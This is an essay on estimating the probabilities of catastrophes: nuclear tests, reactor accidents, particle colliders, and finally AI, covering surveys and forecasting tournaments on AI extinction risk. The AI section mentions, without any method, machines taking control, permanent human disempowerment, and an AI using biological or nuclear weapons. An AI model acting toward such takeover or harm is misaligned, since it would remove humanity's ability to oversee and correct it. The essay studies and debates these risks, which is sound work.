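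The theory has its own answer to the problem of abandoned plans. When the agent learns something, it keeps a record of what its plan would have earned if it had learned something else. Suppose the inspector finds the additive. The government had planned to deploy in either case, and each case had a probability of one-half.

| Act now | If all harmful technologies contain the additive | If none do | Lowest |
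|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy | 28 + 50 = 78 | 50 + 28 = 78 | 78 |
| Delay | 31.8 + 50 = 81.8 | 35 + 28 = 63 | 63 |

In each sum, the first number comes from the case that has happened and the second from the case that has not. Deployment now has the higher minimum, so the government carries out its plan and has no reason to avoid the inspector. This turns resolute choice into a rule for updating, and the same objection applies. The government knows that the additive is there, so it is not obvious why it should care what it would have earned otherwise.

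Kosoy and Appel also applied the theory to Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A very accurate predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone. Kosoy and Appel treat any case in which the predictor is wrong as infinitely good for the player. An agent that considers only the worst case therefore ignores those cases, so it takes the closed box alone and gets the million.

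Later work has concentrated on how fast such agents can learn. In "Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits" (2024), Kosoy studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among slot machines. Each machine has a set of possible payout distributions, and an opponent may pick a different one from the set on every play. For some classes of machine, she proved a limit on how far the agent's payoff falls short, while it learns, of the best it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets. Appel and Kosoy extended these results to a much wider range of problems in 2025, but did not address how much computation the learning would take.

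In 2026 infra-Bayesianism is still mathematical research and not a practical method for building AI systems. It also only partly answers Kay and King. The agent does not need a complete theory of the world, but someone must still specify in advance what it could observe and how much each possible history would be worth. A hypothesis that allowed every possibility would always be true, but the agent could learn nothing from it.

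## Nuclear weapons, reactors and colliders, 1942 to 2010

Every rule described so far requires someone to supply the probabilities, or at least the list of outcomes. Between 1942 and 2010, scientists had to do this for three kinds of disaster that had never happened: an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere, a power reactor melting down, and a particle collider destroying the Earth. In each case, people later argued more about how far to trust the figures than about the figures themselves.

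### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could start a nuclear reaction in the air. At a high enough temperature, nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy, which heats the air around them. The reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere if each newly heated region gained more energy from fusion than it lost. Most of the loss is radiation from electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it.

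Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculations in 1946, a year after the first test. Wherever they lacked data, they chose the assumption that made the danger look greater. They still found that the energy losses always exceeded the gains, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that they gave no probability of disaster. They did mention a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

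Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, and Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, had to decide whether to continue. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they continued because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, while trying to work out how great the danger was.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, but it was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the limit as one in three million, nine times smaller.

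Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a leading theorist at Los Alamos, about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Compton probably did say it and regarded three in a million as roughly the most he could accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equals an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

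Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. When the story of Compton's limit resurfaced in the 1970s, he replied that ignition was "simply impossible". The two statements are compatible because a calculation showing that something is impossible can still have a small chance of being wrong.

At the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, according to his account quoted on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

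Los Alamos calculated correctly for the atmosphere but badly underestimated the power of a bomb nine years later. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, a bomb predicted to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). The designers had neglected the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

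### The Reactor Safety Study

For nuclear power, there were at least records of pumps, pipes and valves. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). His team spent three years and about four million dollars on what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400.

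American commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which was too short a record to show much about how likely one was. The probability of going that long without a melt would be 99 per cent if the chance of one were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and still 82 per cent if it were 1 in 1,000.

Rasmussen's team therefore divided accidents into smaller failures. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

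Suppose, using invented figures, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and either of two emergency pumps can then cool the reactor. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and a meltdown happens this way once in 10 million years. But suppose a fire or a maintenance error disables both pumps together one time in 1,000. The probability of losing both is then about 1 in 900, eleven times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Overlooking it means treating connected events as independent, the same error as counting one clue twice in Turing's sums.

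The team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected that most melts would kill nobody in the short term. For 100 reactors, they put the yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million, about the same as for a meteor striking an American population centre. They said these probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. They conceded that nobody could prove their list of accidents complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed anything important. They left society to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

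In 1977 the commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the use of fault and event trees. They could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate. Other errors made the risk look too high. For example, the study gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Lewis and colleagues also thought it impossible in principle to prove that a fault tree is complete.

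The error bounds matter even if the central estimate is right. A factor of five gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year. At the upper end, 100 reactors would average about one melt every 40 years. If the true factor were 50, the upper end would be 1 in 400, or one melt every four years. A regulator following the lowest-expectation rule would use the upper figure to decide whether to license reactors, so an error in the width of the range could change the decision.

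Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, interruptions to normal operation and human error were important sources of danger. Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. Six months later, on 28 March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had an accident that combined all three. The normal water supply failed, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped and nobody died immediately.

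The accident showed that the study had identified the right dangers, and its mild effects fitted the team's prediction for a typical melt. But the accident was also evidence that melts were more likely than the team had estimated. By then, American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The probability of at least one melt in that time was about 2 per cent if the rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 18 per cent if it was 1 in 2,000. The accident therefore favoured the higher rate by a factor of about nine, or between nine and ten decibans. This is substantial evidence from a single event, but not enough to establish the rate.

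The industry defended the central estimate but conceded that Rasmussen's team might have been too confident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's average figures were 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison with operating experience, cites another industry report, which held that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so.

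### Particle colliders

Records of past failures were no help in judging whether a particle collider could destroy the planet. The question became public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the alarm to the physicist Frank Wilczek, who was trying to calm fears about black holes but added that the machine might produce strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it had converted the whole Earth into the same matter. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but his remark brought a surge of media inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

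Wilczek then joined Jaffe, Busza and a third physicist in writing a safety report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They considered three dangers and ruled out the first, black holes, because gravity would be far too weak in the collisions. The second was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, in which case a violent enough collision could start a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything.

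The main evidence against this came from cosmic rays, fast particles that have collided throughout the history of the universe. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us, and none has triggered such a change. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability of disaster.

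The argument is weaker for strangelets. The Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei in cosmic rays and iron on its surface. But a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so any strangelet would fly off at high speed and might break up. A head-on collision in a machine could leave a strangelet nearly stationary. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz therefore studied cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. The three physicists calculated from the number of observed supernovae that the probability of disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. Their paper *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* called the machine safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

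Kent objected that these limits were too high, given what was at stake. With six billion people alive, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means an expected loss of 120 lives. The weakest limit in the Brookhaven report, 10⁻⁵, means an expected loss of 60,000. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at their limit the expected number of disasters in that time would be one. Kent compared the risk with the rules for radiation hazards and argued that the probability of disaster should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations.

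In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven physicists wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed this after Kent's criticism and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to obtain new authorisation. He stressed that the limits were upper bounds, not estimates. The Moon's survival can show that the probability is below some figure, but the true probability may be far lower. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, which they thought was enough to exclude the disaster without the evidence from the Moon.

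RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the astronomical argument. If collisions destroyed planets, anyone able to ask the question would still live on a planet that had survived. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year.

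The next dispute was about whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, could produce dangerous black holes. Physicists had assumed that any black holes it produced would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed a black hole evaporating. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the collider was safe. Several theories imply that the black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. And if they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

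CERN's own *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found "no basis for any concerns". Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). CERN began high-energy collisions in 2010, and neither machine has caused a disaster. But this is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because a machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth would almost certainly have run safely too.

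### When the safety argument may be wrong

Mangano's figure is so small that the possibility of a mistake matters far more than the figure itself. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it is false, and the catastrophe could happen in both cases. By the rules of probability,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg observe that a safety report gives only this probability. But a government needs to know P(X).

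In their example, a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, and the argument behind that figure has one chance in a thousand of being flawed. If it is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a billion to the total probability. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the figure in the report. The table shows how the total depends on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

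| Probability of disaster if the argument is flawed | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻⁹ |

The second term is larger unless the probability of disaster, given that the argument fails, is below one in a million. If the report's estimate had been 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the total in the first row would still be about one in a million.

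Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments are flawed from a statistical study of biomedical papers, which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked as closely as the leading journals do. They also separate three sources of error. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out, as at Castle Bravo. The calculation may contain a mistake, as when a Mars spacecraft was lost because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake.

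Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They did not say this last probability was higher, but thought nobody had given a substantial reason to believe it was lower. They concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

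The weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, and they admit that hardly anyone knows much about it. A flaw in a safety argument does not show that the danger is real. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw, yet their corrected limit was lower than the one it replaced. Many retractions also involve mistakes that would not reverse a paper's conclusion. And there was reason to doubt that strangelets would cause a disaster even before anyone had worked out a safety argument, since a disaster required several unlikely things to be true together. If the probability of disaster given a flaw could reasonably be anything from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the total in the table ranges from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. The formula then gives a range instead of a precise figure, and the choice may depend on the rule for dealing with ranges.

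More arguments can lower the upper end of the range. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the probability that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's three arguments also help, but less than independent arguments would, because the same people made all three and some of the physics is shared.

Ord and colleagues also considered whether their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. They replied that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The risk would still be higher than the report's one in a billion even after allowing for the chance that they are wrong. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the report's figure is correct and a 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million, the average is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1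 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million.

The formula may also make Compton's number easier to understand. If the calculation about the atmosphere had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one in a thousand chance of ignition, the combined chance would be one in a million, close to his limit. As Kent said, no calculation of nuclear reactions could produce such a figure. Someone might still reach it by judging how far to trust the calculation.

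### The precautionary principle

When the probability is this uncertain, some governments and campaigners appeal to the precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of "full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further by calling for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Neither version specifies how plausible a threat has to be.

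Treating the principle as the worst-case rule makes it precise but often too cautious, because the rule depends only on the worst outcomes.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) therefore limited the rule to cases that meet three conditions, which he took from John Rawls:

- The people choosing have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain above the level that the worst-case rule guarantees.
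- The acts that the rule rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.

In 2006 he added a fourth condition, that the threat must be realistic. He argued that climate change meets the original three because the probability of abrupt change is unknown, the results could be catastrophic, and stabilising emissions would cost only about 2 per cent of world production.

The table applies all four conditions to the earlier cases.

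| Condition | First atomic test | Power reactors | Colliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Yes | Partly | Yes, only upper limits |
| Little to gain | No | No | Arguable |
| Unacceptable outcome | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Realistic threat | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |

The atomic test fails the second condition if the alternative was a German victory. However, Compton told Buck that even a German victory would be better than ignition. If he had followed the worst-case rule, he would have stopped the project however small the chance of ignition. Instead he set a limit on the probability, which makes sense only if the bomb was worth some risk. There was less to gain by the time of the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier, although the war with Japan continued.

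Reactors clearly fail the second condition, because the electricity they supply would otherwise come from sources with dangers of their own. Lewis and colleagues recommended that the government assess the risks of those sources too. The worst accident in Rasmussen's study would kill about 3,300 people soon afterwards, which is within the range of disasters that society already risks by building dams.

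Colliders come closest to meeting the conditions. Physicists would lose knowledge by not running them, but many people would think that a small loss compared with losing the Earth. Whether the worst-case rule applies then depends almost entirely on whether the threat is realistic. Jaffe and colleagues thought that established physics excluded it, and someone who agrees has no reason to apply the rule. But it is hard to call a threat unrealistic without judging its probability to be very low, and under the first condition there is no reliable probability to use. The philosopher David Resnik tried to separate plausibility from probability by asking whether there are scientific arguments for a threat. He allowed that a threat could be plausible in this sense even if it was almost impossible. Strangelets might well pass this test, although a physicist could fairly ask why anyone should give up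 a collider because of an almost impossible threat.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle can also seem to forbid every option, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued. Building reactors risks a meltdown, but not building them may mean burning more coal, which also kills people. Defenders reply that the principle applies only to serious threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a good reply for colliders, since leaving one switched off creates no comparable danger. It is less convincing for reactors, and for the atomic bomb in 1942, when both building it and leaving it to Germany seemed to risk disaster.

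The worst-case rule itself never forbids everything, because some act always has the least bad worst outcome. But that act may not be the one people would call precautionary. In an example by Hansson, a lake may be dying, and a chemical that might save it would harm the animals that drink from it. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

| Act | Only the chemical would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
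|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under the worst-case rule, doing nothing is the right choice, because −12 is better than −17. Under minimax regret, adding the chemical is the right choice, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, but other writers prefer minimax regret because it takes account of what people give up by being cautious.

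## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, 1951 to 2026

Physicists defending a particle collider could argue that the Moon has survived similar particle collisions for billions of years, but there is no comparable record for machines more capable than people. Turing and Good both expected such machines and worried about them decades before anyone collected estimates of the danger.

### Turing and Good on machines that surpass people

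In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk the same year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He was judging when machines might surpass people, and he left open how likely they were to do so.

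Good's paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) described a machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

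"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", published by I. J. Good in 1965, opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines.

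Neither man used decibans to weigh the evidence for a machine takeover in these works. That would have required the probability of each piece of evidence with and without a coming takeover, and there were no past takeovers from which to estimate those probabilities. Good gave a rough probability that the machine would be invented, but he did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Surveys of AI researchers

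The research group AI Impacts first asked AI researchers for such probabilities in 2016, and repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023. Each participant asked about extinction received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

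| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The medians are also inconsistent with one another. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be a more probable cause than AI in general, yet its median is twice as high. The same two questions had produced the same two medians in the previous survey. Different people answered each question, so no respondent was inconsistent, but a small change of wording doubled the median answer.

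Another difficulty is that "extinction or disempowerment" covers very different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates cases in which AI first causes a catastrophe from cases in which it does not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. A researcher who thinks the second kind likely and the first almost impossible could give the same answer as someone who believes the reverse.

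The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on the subject at Harvard, attendees gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to nearly the same question as the first in the table. In another survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the participants who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn about it.

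### Forecasting tournaments

People answering a survey may spend only a minute on a question. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted more careful answers, so it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts as well as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts after discussion, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute.

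Nobody can collect a prize for being right about extinction in 2100. For the distant questions, the organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The median forecasts were:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
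| Over 10% of people die within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', but individual estimates differed far more. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

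But even the lower median, 0.38 per cent, is far higher than the risks debated for colliders. With eight billion people alive, it is equivalent to an expected loss of about 30 million lives, whereas Kent had objected to a limit on collider risk equivalent to 120 lives. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among different dangers to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

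Part of the disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants were told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour at low cost, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The gap remained large, so most of it must come from disagreement about what powerful AI would do. Sceptics argued that killing people in remote places would be difficult and pointless. Others replied that an AI system could use biological or nuclear weapons, and that it might need to succeed only once.

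By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of the danger somewhat, but on their own assumptions, those estimates would rise only to about 1 per cent even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2070.

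The institute also tried to settle the disagreement by bringing together 22 people from opposite sides to work out which events before 2030 would do most to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent.

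### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts several times a year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) analysed the forecasts of 339 of them on many aspects of AI. About half of the total variation in these forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about AI killing more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The experts answered for a scenario in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

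| AI progress up to 2030 | Median by 2030 | Median by 2050 | Median by 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Combining the two rows would require weighting each by the probability of its scenario. An earlier round of the panel does not supply these weights, although it seems to. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that participants had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" when looking back in 2030, so their answers do not reveal how probable they thought rapid progress was. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 40 per cent chance, and expects everyone to agree afterwards about what happened, might answer 40 as an average or 0 as the most likely result.

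In 2026, superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for experts and 35 per cent for the public. The superforecasters' disagreement with experts in the tournament was about whether AI could kill a large share of humanity.

Estimates are also high among people who work on AI safety. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a survey held in February 2026, before a meeting on existential risk. Its 59 participants answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range from 5 to 95 per cent.

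The question did not mention AI, so the figures cover every cause. One participant put the probability of extinction alone below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. People who think the danger is small are also unlikely to build a career around it or attend such a meeting, and critics complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is, though it is good evidence of what this community believes.

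### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use any of these figures. They think forecasters cannot justify a probability for AI risk by pointing to past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement.

Insurers can use past cases because they have records of many similar drivers. A different choice of records might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused many deaths. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting deaths caused by AI so far would not help either because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there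 have been too few to establish a trend, and they involve current systems and not the future ones people fear. Knight's manufacturer had the same difficulty, since he had no group of similar factory extensions to consult.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extend that relationship to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the probability depends on inventions and on what governments do. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control an AI with that much computing power.

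The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. The XPT participants had months to persuade each other, but the highest quarter of experts' estimates were still at least 100 times the lowest quarter of superforecasters' estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. Forecasters also try to allow for the chance that their whole understanding of the problem is wrong. They have to guess this chance because, as with a flawed safety argument for a collider, a model cannot be used to calculate the probability of its own failure.

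They also suspect that the guesses are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring methods also penalise low forecasts severely. The logarithmic score, which works like Good's fee for advisers, has no limit on the penalty for wrongly calling something impossible. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be one in a million or 10 per cent does best by reporting the average, about 5 per cent.

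### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that being right about other things is enough to make a forecaster with no theory trustworthy on rare events. In their calculation, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they predict. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that F had the better logarithmic score. G could therefore exaggerate the probability of every rare danger without anyone noticing.

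The number is large because F and G predict different events in this example, and luck in how the events turn out makes the small difference in skill hard to detect. If both predict the same events, most of that luck cancels out. The average difference in score per event is then about 1/40,000, with a variance of the same size, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If all the events have a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 are enough.

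Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. A forecaster who gives 1 per cent to each of 1,000 unrelated events should expect about ten of them to happen. If the true probability of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. Detecting exaggeration of rare dangers requires a large collection of rare events to test forecasters on, and someone who judged dam failures and plane crashes well might still judge AI poorly.

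Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of nearer events, such as the effects of AI on jobs, because people can check them. Such forecasts have not yet shown whose estimates of extinction risk are more reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* assessed predictions by a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The group's median forecasts were mostly accurate for benchmarks related to AI research. But the XPT superforecasters, whose median estimate for extinction was below 1 per cent, were as accurate overall as the experts in their tournament.

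### Can anyone refuse to give a number?

A common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government has to act, and its choice implies a probability whether or not it states one. In one example, a government that maximises expected utility and chooses to delay a technology, rather than deploy or ban it, must put the probability of harm between about 0.032 and 0.4375.

The reply establishes less than it seems to, because a decision to delay implies only that the government's probability lies somewhere in a wide range, and only if the government maximises expected utility. A government that used the lowest-expectation rule with a range of 0.01 to 0.30 would also delay, without believing in any single figure. Still, the reply is right that refusing to estimate a danger does not make the decision neutral. One reader of the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions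 on AI development were unnecessary if nobody could estimate the risk. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. The Wingspread Statement put that burden on whoever proposes a dangerous activity. The disagreement is therefore partly about politics, and would remain even if everyone accepted the same range.

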